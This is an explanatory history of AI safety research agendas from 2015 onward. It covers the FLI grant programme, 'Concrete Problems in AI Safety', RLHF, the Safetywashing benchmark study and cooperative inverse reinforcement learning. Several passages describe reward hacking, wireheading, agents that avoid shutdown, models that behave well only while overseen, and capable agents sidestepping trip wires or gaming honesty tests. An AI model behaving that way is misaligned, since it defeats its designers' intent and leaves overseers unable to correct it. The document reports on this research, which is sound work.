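The open letter that followed, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is much milder and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. It recommends research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and says "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people signed it, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the president of the main American AI association, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun has since become a prominent critic of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, but nothing in the letter conflicts with his criticism.

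### Four engineering headings

The letter came with a longer document by Russell; Max Tegmark, a physicist and the institute's president; and Daniel Dewey, then at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. *AI Magazine* published the document that December under the same title as the letter (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2015). Its short-term and long-term halves share four technical headings, and the short-term half also covers law and economics.

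For *verification*, the established field was formal methods, and its leading example was seL4, an operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. The near-term problem was to extend such proofs to systems like self-driving cars, whose designers only partly know the surroundings and whose software may keep learning. Russell and colleagues also mentioned control theory under verification rather than under "control". In the long-term half, the verification section presents MIRI's successor problem as a hard case in software verification and cites a MIRI report by Fallenstein and Soares.

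*Validity* concerns whether a system that meets its specification does what people wanted. A verification theorem shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still go wrong if φ is false or ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can dump its bin on the floor and start again. Here Russell and colleagues drew on software engineering, machine learning and ethics. Their long-term worries were that a very capable agent might take control of its own reward signal, and that nobody can write down human values completely. One approach they suggested was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. They also put MIRI's work on decision theory and logical uncertainty under this heading.

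The *security* section builds on the established field of computer security, and the near-term problems it covers are intruders and exploitable bugs. In the long term, the attacker might be the AI system itself, so the document proposes research on "containers" to hold it.

*Control* is about whether people can still intervene once a system is running. The document cites research on teams of humans and machines, and its near-term example is how an automated car should return control to its driver. The long-term discussion starts from the argument that avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources would help a system with almost any task. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it doesn't tend to do these things. The section ends with the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

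### What became of Bostrom's argument

Bostrom had argued that pursuing a harmless-sounding goal could lead a machine far more capable than people to destroy them. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, relays an example in which an AI told to maximise a factory's output of paperclips converts the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips.

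The priorities document kept much of the technical content of *Superintelligence*, citing it on agents that manipulate their rewards, containers, deliberately limited goals, and indirect ways of specifying goals. It made weaker claims about the stakes and the odds. Bostrom wrote of extinction, while Russell and colleagues wrote that failures of validity "could carry correspondingly higher costs". They argued that the chance of human-level AI only had to be non-negligible to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. The document mentioned a threat to humanity only in a quotation from a Stanford study, shortly after quoting a panel of AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion.

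They left out most of Bostrom's strategic argument. *Superintelligence* warned that the first superintelligent system might gain enough of a lead to take over the world, and that rival projects would be tempted to skimp on safety. It also warned that a machine might behave well only while its makers could still stop it. Leaving out this last warning is the most serious omission for a technical agenda, because such a machine would pass the tests engineers use to decide whether a system is ready. The closest they came to mentioning it was a remark under security about attacks from "within" a system.

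A research agenda has less need than a book to argue that disaster is likely, and anyone who read the long-term half would have found an open discussion of loss of control. But people could sign the letter after reading only one page. The broad wording also left room for later work with the original aim. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda devoted to existential risk, describes many of its research directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities, though plenty of ordinary engineering would fit those priorities equally well.

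### The grant round

On 15 January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million for research. He explained, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Siegel 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). He had just spoken at the conference and was already an adviser to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the signatures were probably not what first convinced him. Newspapers soon added the talk of a robot uprising that the letter had left out. The Christian Science Monitor's headline was *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*.

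The Future of Life Institute offered about $6 million in the first round. Its call for proposals, reproduced in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gave priority to research that would keep AI safe even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". Applicants could meet this aim by studying advanced future systems directly or by studying a near-term problem whose solution was likely to be a first step towards solving a long-term one. The institute also told researchers that a good candidate for the National Science Foundation or a company laboratory would generally not be a good candidate for its grants.

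Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million between them. In July the institute announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million. (The individual awards in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to $6.7 million.)

Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this. It had made AI risk a priority that March, and it regarded the call as the first to offer money explicitly for mainstream academic work on the subject. It judged that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and worried that rejection might put talented applicants off safety research for good. It also wanted a say in the process, and one of its advisers, Dario Amodei, joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals. Ten advanced, and four won grants. About eight of the 37 winners had been below the funding line when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute.

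### Sorting the 37 projects

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* summarizes every project, and the grant programme's page adds some missing technical abstracts. In the table below, each project counts once, under the field whose methods it proposed to use, except that training courses and meetings have their own row. A project counts as addressing advanced systems if its title, summary or abstract refers, even in passing, to AI with general abilities at or above the human level, or to AI that improves itself.

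| Field | Projects | Amount | Projects addressing advanced systems | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 25 | $4.03m | 7 | $1.00m |
| Policy, strategy and forecasting | 4 | $1.77m | 4 | $1.77m |
| Law, ethics and economics | 4 | $0.46m | 1 | $0.13m |
| Training and meetings | 4 | $0.45m | 1 | $0.11m |
| Total | 37 | $6.70m | 13 | $3.01m |

About a third of the projects, with 45 percent of the money, referred to the kind of system that had motivated the programme. Half of that money went to a single award of $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge policy centre under Bostrom. In computer science, such projects received a quarter of the money. None of the six projects on making statistical predictions more reliable or secure referred to such a system.

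Some cases are arguable. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, proposed systems that would act as a human overseer would have wanted, even on questions too complex for the overseer to work out alone. That surely concerns advanced AI, but the project summary never mentions human-level ability. Counting this project and the four other closest cases would raise the total to 18, still just under half.

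The test also measures only what applicants chose to write for the public. A project that failed it may still have been a good first step of the kind the call invited. For instance, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University proposed learning systems that notice when they face something their designers never anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask for help. Advanced systems would need that ability as much as present ones. But the programme funded such work because it expected the lessons to carry over to advanced systems, and most of the technical summaries don't argue that they would.

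In its grant call, the institute had roughly forecast spending 50 percent of the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, and 15 percent each on education and on law, ethics and economics. It gave 60 percent to computer science, 26 percent to policy, and about 7 percent to each of the other two categories.

### Respectability, and work that would have happened anyway

About a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy concluded that the grants had made AI safety research seem more legitimate and had prompted researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they might contribute, though it was unsure how large these effects were. Events in AI research support this conclusion. Dietterich gave the 2016 presidential address of the main American AI association on making AI robust. That summer, researchers from Stanford, Oregon State, Cambridge and MIRI jointly ran a workshop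 on reliable machine learning at one of the field's leading conferences. A programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell pressed for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals.

Bostrom's book, public warnings from Musk and Stephen Hawking, and rapid progress in AI were also drawing attention to the subject in the same months, so the letter and the grants account for only part of the interest. Still, the approach from the foundation is a specific effect with a plausible cause, which is evidence that most field-building programmes lack.

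A less flattering reading is that many recipients took the money for work they would have done anyway. As the projects went on, Open Philanthropy grew more concerned about proposals that nominally addressed AI safety but continued what the researchers were already doing. It named no one, to avoid harming reputations.

The public record contains some hints that the grants mostly attracted researchers who were already close to the field. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon proposed to extend KeYmaera, a verification tool that Platzer had already developed and used to analyse an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The call for proposals asked finalists to explain how the project fitted their present research. At least 13 of the 37 project leaders had been at the Puerto Rico conference. The awards were also small. Many projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, less than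 Open Philanthropy would have expected a single graduate student to cost. If Myers is right that moving scientists any distance from their past work takes far more money, grants of this size would mostly attract people who were already close to it.

Publications are weak evidence either way. Open Philanthropy repeated the Future of Life Institute's figure of 43 peer-reviewed papers. The institute's published list also has 43 entries, but it includes working papers and a 2013 technical report that predates the programme. Some entries are clearly about advanced AI, such as a paper on agents that people can safely interrupt. Others are on ordinary computer science topics, such as hash functions and privacy in statistical inference.

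Those who "would have done it anyway" include both academics who may have relabelled existing projects and people who already cared about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy thought that eight grants went to members of the effective altruism community who were somewhat likely to pursue similar projects regardless, and that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would also have gone ahead. These projects were the most likely to serve the original aim, so the grants may have changed little even where the work kept to that aim. Open Philanthropy also identified nine projects, with low confidence, as both promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme.

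Continuity with a researcher's earlier work proves little by itself, because a researcher can apply an old method to a new problem. Russell did this with his own award, the largest for a single project at $342,727. He had published on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998. The new proposal turned it into a game between a person and a machine that must learn what the person wants, with the stated aim of aligning machines that might one day reason better than people.

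The evidence better supports the respectability reading, at least for the letter. No one has shown that the grants changed what researchers studied, because no one has compared the winners with the roughly 260 unsuccessful applicants, as Mancuso and Broström did for grant applicants in Sweden. That comparison would be difficult now because the rejected proposals are confidential.

The small budgets had another drawback. Organisers told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some applicants from leading institutions with strong proposals dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. Only two of the 37 summaries described projects that would study deep learning directly, and those two received about 2 percent of the money.

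## Restating safety as a set of machine learning problems, from 2016

The 2015 grants had largely missed deep learning, the method behind recent successes in image recognition, video games and Go. In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of five problems that they thought people working on deep learning could start experimenting on straight away. Three of the six worked at Google Brain, and the others at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Four of the six advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI, so the list also shows what research they preferred to MIRI's.

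They mentioned superintelligence mainly to set it aside. Public debate about superintelligent agents with the wrong goals could, they thought, lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their own subject was *accidents*, in which a designer has some task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. Bostrom's paperclip factory fits that definition, but so does a speech recogniser that mishears a noisy recording and reports its mistake with high confidence. They illustrated the five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

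- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish the job.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and people have time to answer only a few of its questions.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out mopping techniques, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
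- **Distributional shift:** the robot cleans an office with harsh chemicals that worked well on factory floors.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when people know what they want but can't often check whether the robot is doing it. The last two problems, unsafe exploration and distributional shift, can occur even if the objective is right, because the robot is still learning or has learned from the wrong examples.

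Machine-learning researchers already had a large literature on safe exploration and distributional shift. They had written much less about side effects and reward hacking, which were closer to the concerns of MIRI and Bostrom. Listing all five problems together made the unfamiliar ones look like ordinary gaps in the literature. Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI and Bostrom's institute near the end of the paper, under the heading "Futurist Community", but described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own.

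The argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gain power also reappears in the paper, as a technical suggestion about side effects. Designers might penalise a robot for its *empowerment*, a quantity from information theory:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A stands for the agent's possible actions and S′ for the state of the world afterwards. I is the mutual information between them, which measures in bits how much the actions determine the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with a key has more. Amodei and colleagues went on to point out faults in the idea. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it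 later. Such faults are easier to find in a formula than in a general warning about power, and this was much of the appeal of stating safety problems mathematically.

### Reward hacking as a student project

Theorists had worried about *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal instead of earning the reward. If a person supplies the reward, a capable agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. Amodei and colleagues repeated this concern but treated wireheading as an extreme form of *reward hacking*, which means satisfying an objective as written while defeating its purpose. Engineers were familiar with milder cases. A genetic algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Similarly, if a designer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards a cleaning robot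 for using it, the robot may pour bleach down the drain.

To study the problem, they proposed building on the "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own perceptions. In outline, a student could use one like this:

1. Take any game in which an agent learns from rewards. Let *s* be the true state of the game and *o*(*s*) what the agent's sensors report.
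2. Add a box that lets the agent replace the report with *d*(*o*(*s*)), where the agent chooses *d*.
3. Reward the agent for what it sees, *r*(*d*(*o*(*s*))), and separately record how well it is really playing, *u*(*s*).
4. Train the agent and compare the two scores.

The agent can raise *r* by playing better or by choosing a *d* that always shows a winning position. If it learns to do the second, *r* climbs to its maximum while *u* stays low. A proposed remedy works if *u* rises too, including in games its inventor didn't use to develop it. Researchers can run the experiment on an ordinary computer, whatever they think about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues also hoped for more natural versions, such as a physics simulation in which an agent could bend the light around it.

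*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced a set of small test environments built on a similar principle. Each environment has a reward and a separate measure of performance. In the test for side effects, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent earns its reward for reaching a goal and has to move a box on the way. The performance measure deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent can't get it out.

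Agents this simple don't know that anyone is testing them. Bostrom had warned about machines that behave well only while people can stop them. Amodei and colleagues came closest to this warning when they discussed "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would raise an alarm if an agent exploited them. They admitted that a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. But they gave this possibility only one sentence, as a limitation of trip wires, and the delusion-box experiment does not test it.

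The framing appealed to the people it was meant for. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a blog post from June 2018, quotes the head of the Allen Institute for AI calling worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. The blogger thought safety researchers could narrow the gap between themselves and these scientists by working on problems they could test now, and listed *Concrete Problems* as the first example.

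### Christiano's case for studying known techniques

MIRI's supporters could still object that researchers could learn little about advanced AI from experiments on existing systems. In November 2016, Christiano responded that engineers might build AI with human-level abilities by scaling up known techniques, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and put its probability at more than 10 percent.

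In that case, he argued, there was little to gain by waiting. Reinforcement learning trains a system to score well on a signal that a computer can easily calculate, such as a company's profit. Nobody knew how to use it to make a system act on what people really wanted, and building a more powerful version would not solve this. Most of what researchers would learn in the meantime, such as the best network design, would hardly affect the problem. Even if the right solution depended entirely on some unknown detail, they could work on the most likely possibility. If that possibility has probability *p*, knowing the detail in advance would make their work at most 1/*p* times as efficient. For *p* = 1/4, waiting would save at most three-quarters of the effort but delay the work by years.

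Christiano also thought that an hour of alignment work might be ten times as valuable if advanced AI arrived within 15 years as it would be if AI came later, and that AI that arrived early was most likely to be prosaic. Some researchers at MIRI believed that nobody could align such systems. Christiano replied that it is very hard to be confident that a problem has no solution. He added that strong evidence of failure would be valuable, because it would show companies and governments that they had to coordinate.

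His argument gave people worried about advanced AI a reason other than respectability or grants to join machine learning. His 10 percent now looks low, since companies built today's systems mostly by scaling up methods descended from those of 2016. But he was arguing for work on problems that would persist as systems became more capable, and much machine-learning research on "robustness" or "reliability" does not address such problems.

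### Benchmarks and a rule about capabilities

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, revised the list for larger models. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. The four researchers grouped the problems under four headings: robustness (withstanding unusual events and attacks), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment, and systemic safety, which includes using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks. Under the first two, they repeatedly asked for new benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing research groups' systems. A test of rare events might be a good start, because a driving system that recognises ordinary stop signs may still fail when the sign is on a T-shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down.

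Hendrycks and a co-author explained the strategy behind this in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts from 2022. They argued that conceptual research like MIRI's was hard to expand because few people could contribute to a field that had not yet settled its questions. The machine-learning community was large and unusually good at solving technical problems once somebody had defined them. A benchmark defines a problem well enough for researchers outside the safety field to work on it, and they can publish their results at a conference without first accepting an argument about extinction.

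The 2021 paper said little about extinction because, as Hendrycks explained in the 2022 series, it was written for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". The paper argued that models should be honest because people supervising a model need an accurate impression of what it believes. The series instead warned that a deceptive model might hide its plans and carry them out once humans could no longer correct it. Both reasons support the same first experiments, but a researcher who had read only the paper would have less cause to ask whether an honesty test still works on a model that is trying to pass it.

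The series also said that safety research should have minimal "capabilities externalities", meaning it should do very little to make AI systems more capable in general. Hendrycks and his co-author counted reasoning, planning, prediction and helpfulness among general capabilities. They thought the rule mattered more as the field grew, because a side effect that is harmless in one laboratory could be serious across thousands. Their example was image classifiers, which tend to get better at noticing anomalies as they get better at ordinary recognition. If that trend held, even a classifier with perfect recognition would have only about an 88 percent chance of ranking a random anomaly as stranger than a random normal image. Under the rule, safety researchers should look for methods that improve anomaly detection beyond what the trend predicts.

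Christiano thought this rule would exclude too much. He preferred research that added ten units of safety and one of capability to research that added one unit of safety and no capability. He estimated that if a tenth of all researchers worked on safety and ignored the rule completely, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1 percent. Defenders of the rule answered that researchers under commercial pressure are bad at making such trade-offs honestly, so a simple prohibition would work better. Both sides still needed to know which safety research was distinct from capability research.

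### Testing the safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to do this with data. Hendrycks was the senior author, and most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit he directs. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as safety research when it improves safety no more than it improves everything else.

They began with 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and put the results in a table *B* with one row per model and one column per test. After rescaling each column to have mean 0 and variance 1, they used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighting of the tests along which the models differ most. Each model *i* then gets a single score:

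Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

Among the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in test results. It ranged from 4.85 for a large Mixtral model to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model. Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking by capability (Spearman's correlation). A correlation of 100 percent means the two orders are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They reversed the scores on some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

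| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
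| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. By that standard, the first five rows also count as capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with general capability, so a company could raise its score on these just by training a larger model.

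Their example of calibration shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. A calibrated model that says it is 70 percent sure is right 70 percent of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and its confidence is always 60 percent. Its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. Another model is right 99 percent of the time but its confidence is always 90 percent, so it scores 0.0081 + 0.0099 = 0.018. The second model is worse calibrated but gets a far better score, because the second term rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy,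 compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first term alone.

A high correlation with capability suggests that a safety property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers might spend their time better elsewhere. The property can still be important, and some experiments that use the benchmark can still be valid. A researcher who compares two training methods on the same model, for example, holds most of its capability constant. Ren and colleagues doubted that such good practice would last. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of unambiguous questions as a point of comparison. Scores on these questions had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

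A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would have one too. WMDP scores are as strongly correlated with capability as TruthfulQA scores, but negatively, because WMDP counts dangerous knowledge against a model. Ren and colleagues accepted WMDP because ordinary progress makes its score worse, which leaves a problem for safety researchers to work on.

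The study and the rule also address different questions. The study measures whether more capable models score better on safety tests, while the rule concerns whether safety research makes models more capable. The 2022 posts had discussed the two questions separately for each area of research. Models may, for instance, gain moral knowledge with little extra work as they become more capable, even if studying moral knowledge adds nothing to their general abilities. Hendrycks had helped to create ETHICS, and the posts had recommended research on moral decision-making as an area where externalities were easy to avoid. The 82.2 percent figure does not refute that claim, but it suggests that such research was less needed than it seemed, at least where it only tested whether models knew what was right.

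Developers of the most capable models may also put more effort into safety training, which would raise the correlation even if the two properties were distinct. Ren and colleagues partly addressed this by testing models before safety training, and the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7 percent.

The study offers suggestive evidence of agenda drift. ANLI, a set of language puzzles chosen to fool the best models of the time, may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its scores had an 81.5 percent correlation with it. The makers' purpose had not changed, but models were no longer so easily fooled. Ren and colleagues also suggested three social causes of safetywashing: work counts as safety research because a safety team did it, companies want good publicity, and applicants adapt their proposals to funders. The last would be relabelling, but they offered no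 data on how common any of the three was.

### Learning from human feedback

Scalable oversight, the third of the 2016 problems, led to the most widely used technique to come out of this agenda. Amodei and colleagues had suggested that an agent should be able to learn Atari games from a small number of direct rewards if it also learned to predict the rest. A year later Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did something similar with human judgements. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices, using the formula

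P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network predicts for the two clips. The agent then trained on the predicted rewards. This worked for Atari games and simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. People could teach an agent complex new behaviours in about an hour.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he had also wanted to get this method, by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), working so that researchers would turn to its deeper flaws. His main concern was systems whose actions people could not judge well enough to reward. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical in the first place, so they had no interest in what would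 go wrong later.

OpenAI's researchers next applied the method to language models, and a team there began to use it in products. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way and released it in November 2022. By one bank's estimate, it had 100 million monthly users in January. Some people who shared Christiano's worries about AI thought this success had done more harm than good. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to investment in AI, and said it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

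Christiano replied that the convenient chat interface and free access mattered more, and that OpenAI could have got much the same result by training the model to imitate good conversations. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, and that the whole ChatGPT release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. He was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once it became clear that the critic was counting all AI spending, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year. The critic thought this money would speed up dangerous AI several times more than the average dollar, because more of it would go directly towards human-level systems.

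They did not settle how much RLHF itself contributed. OpenAI had released one model that learned from highly rated examples and a later one trained with full RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference between them was modest. But OpenAI may have changed the training data too, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to users soon after its launch in 2023, as an example of what companies got without RLHF. That example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

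Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers deserved little credit for it, and if not, the researchers had accelerated AI. Christiano answered that doing something earlier has effects either way, and that the good ones have to be weighed against the bad. This is reasonable, but his estimates of these effects were guesses, as were the critic's.

Companies adopted RLHF because it made their products better, and they did not need to share Christiano's original reason for it. His own aim had not changed, so "agenda drift" does not quite describe this history. He left OpenAI in early 2021 to return to theoretical work on the harder problem, and he warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, which summarises a critical survey, notes that he had called RLHF a "basic solution"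 and that researchers had been documenting its weaknesses for years.

The measurements in *Safetywashing* fit this account. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of how well a model satisfies human preferences, correlated with capability at 78.7 and 62.1 percent. People prefer competent assistants, so a model trained to please them will look better aligned as it becomes more competent. The 2022 posts had left preference learning out of their recommended research for this reason. Neither test reveals much about how to supervise a system when people can't tell whether its work is good, which is what Christiano had hoped to learn.

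The same thing happened to GPQA, a benchmark of science questions so difficult that people without the relevant training could not answer them even with a search engine. It was meant to help researchers study how such people might get truthful answers from a more knowledgeable AI, which would require measuring how often the person ends up with the right answer. Developers instead report how many questions the model gets right, which measures its knowledge of science.

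### What the list left out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five categories in *Concrete Problems* with real failures in working systems. They agreed that the categories describe part of what goes wrong, but thought these neglected engineering practice, organisational culture, and the people a system affects.

For safe exploration, they used the example of the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could supervise operators by reviewing recordings of them but rarely did, and American accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". A machine-learning researcher might design an algorithm that explores more cautiously, which might have saved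 the woman's life but would not have fixed the managers' failure to supervise operators.

A fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 raises a similar difficulty for research on interrupting AI systems. The driver could override the car's automation at any time. But investigators found that he had relied on it too heavily and did not understand its limits, so he was not ready to act when it failed to detect a truck. Researchers studying aircraft autopilots had described such over-reliance decades earlier.

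Raji and Dobbe illustrate scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, a system for recommending cancer treatments on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of Watson's training data, so it learned from guidelines and published studies instead. When regulators approved a new drug based on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. Amodei and colleagues would have looked for a better way to learn from scarce feedback. Raji and Dobbe thought the hospital might have done better not to use machine learning for this task, but a list of machine learning problems is unlikely to include that option.

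The 2016 paper did consider safety engineering. Amodei and colleagues praised the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system and said that no technique for limiting side effects would replace extensive testing. They also noted that engineers in that tradition had done little on modern machine learning. Hendrycks and colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that established software-safety methods would not carry over to systems whose behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers instead of written instructions. But they borrowed from research on how nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers avoid disasters, and used the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to show how competition can undermine safety. By then the agenda included some of what Raji and Dobbe found missing, though mostly as a reason to build better detectors and models.

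The complaint has continued and now extends to benchmarks. Dobbe (2025) directed it at the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments, in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks against established theories of risk in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found technical and social shortcomings in how they measure safety. They recommend working out what benchmarks can't measure and using probabilistic measures of risk. Their criticism is broader than that of Ren and colleagues, because a benchmark could be entirely independent of capability and still give an engineer no information about how likely a system is to hurt someone.

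## Control theory and its definition of a safe system, from 2016

Control theorists ask for more than a good benchmark score. For an autopilot or a power grid, they try to prove that the system will stay within set limits, provided that stated assumptions about the weather or the load hold. AI safety researchers have borrowed from them for two purposes: to describe how a machine could learn what a person wants and, more recently, to keep language models out of harmful states. (The research called "AI control", on getting useful work from models that nobody trusts, shares only the word.)

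### From Kalman to a game between a person and a robot

An engineer who designs a controller usually starts with a cost, such as fuel burned plus distance off course, and calculates the behaviour that minimises it. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked the reverse question, which costs a given behaviour would minimise, and solved some simple cases. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman gave a complete analysis for one class of linear systems, and the problem became known as inverse optimal control.

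For example, let *x* be how far a boat is off course and *u* the rate at which the helmsman changes *x*, so that dx/dt = u. Suppose the helmsman minimises the total over time of qx² + ru², where *q* is the weight on error and *r* the weight on effort. The best rule is then u = −kx, with k = √(q/r). An observer who sees that k = 2 can infer that *q* is four times *r*, but can't infer the value of either, because doubling both would leave the steering unchanged.

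Engineers soon applied the idea to people. They assumed that someone steering by hand was trying to optimise something, and used the steering to work out what that was. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same aim but starts with less information. Kalman's observer knows the full control rule and the system's equations. In inverse reinforcement learning, according to *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020), the observer has only noisy demonstrations and may not know the equations.

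Russell had won his 2015 grant to turn this kind of inference into a game. He, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), with the Future of Life Institute as one of several funders. The researchers thought ordinary inverse reinforcement learning had two faults. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee, when it should learn to help the person get some. The method also assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as possible, but a good teacher would stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

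Their game has two players, a human and a robot:

1. Chance picks a starting state *s* and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human sees θ, though both players know how likely each value was.
2. At each step both players see the state, choose actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ, and see what the other chose.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), and the state changes.

Each player tries to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Because both receive the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it.

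Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples, presumably a reference to Bostrom. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would infer that θ was probably well below 0.5 and make 90 more staples. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot can infer that θ is close to 0.5 and make 50 of each.

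| Human makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

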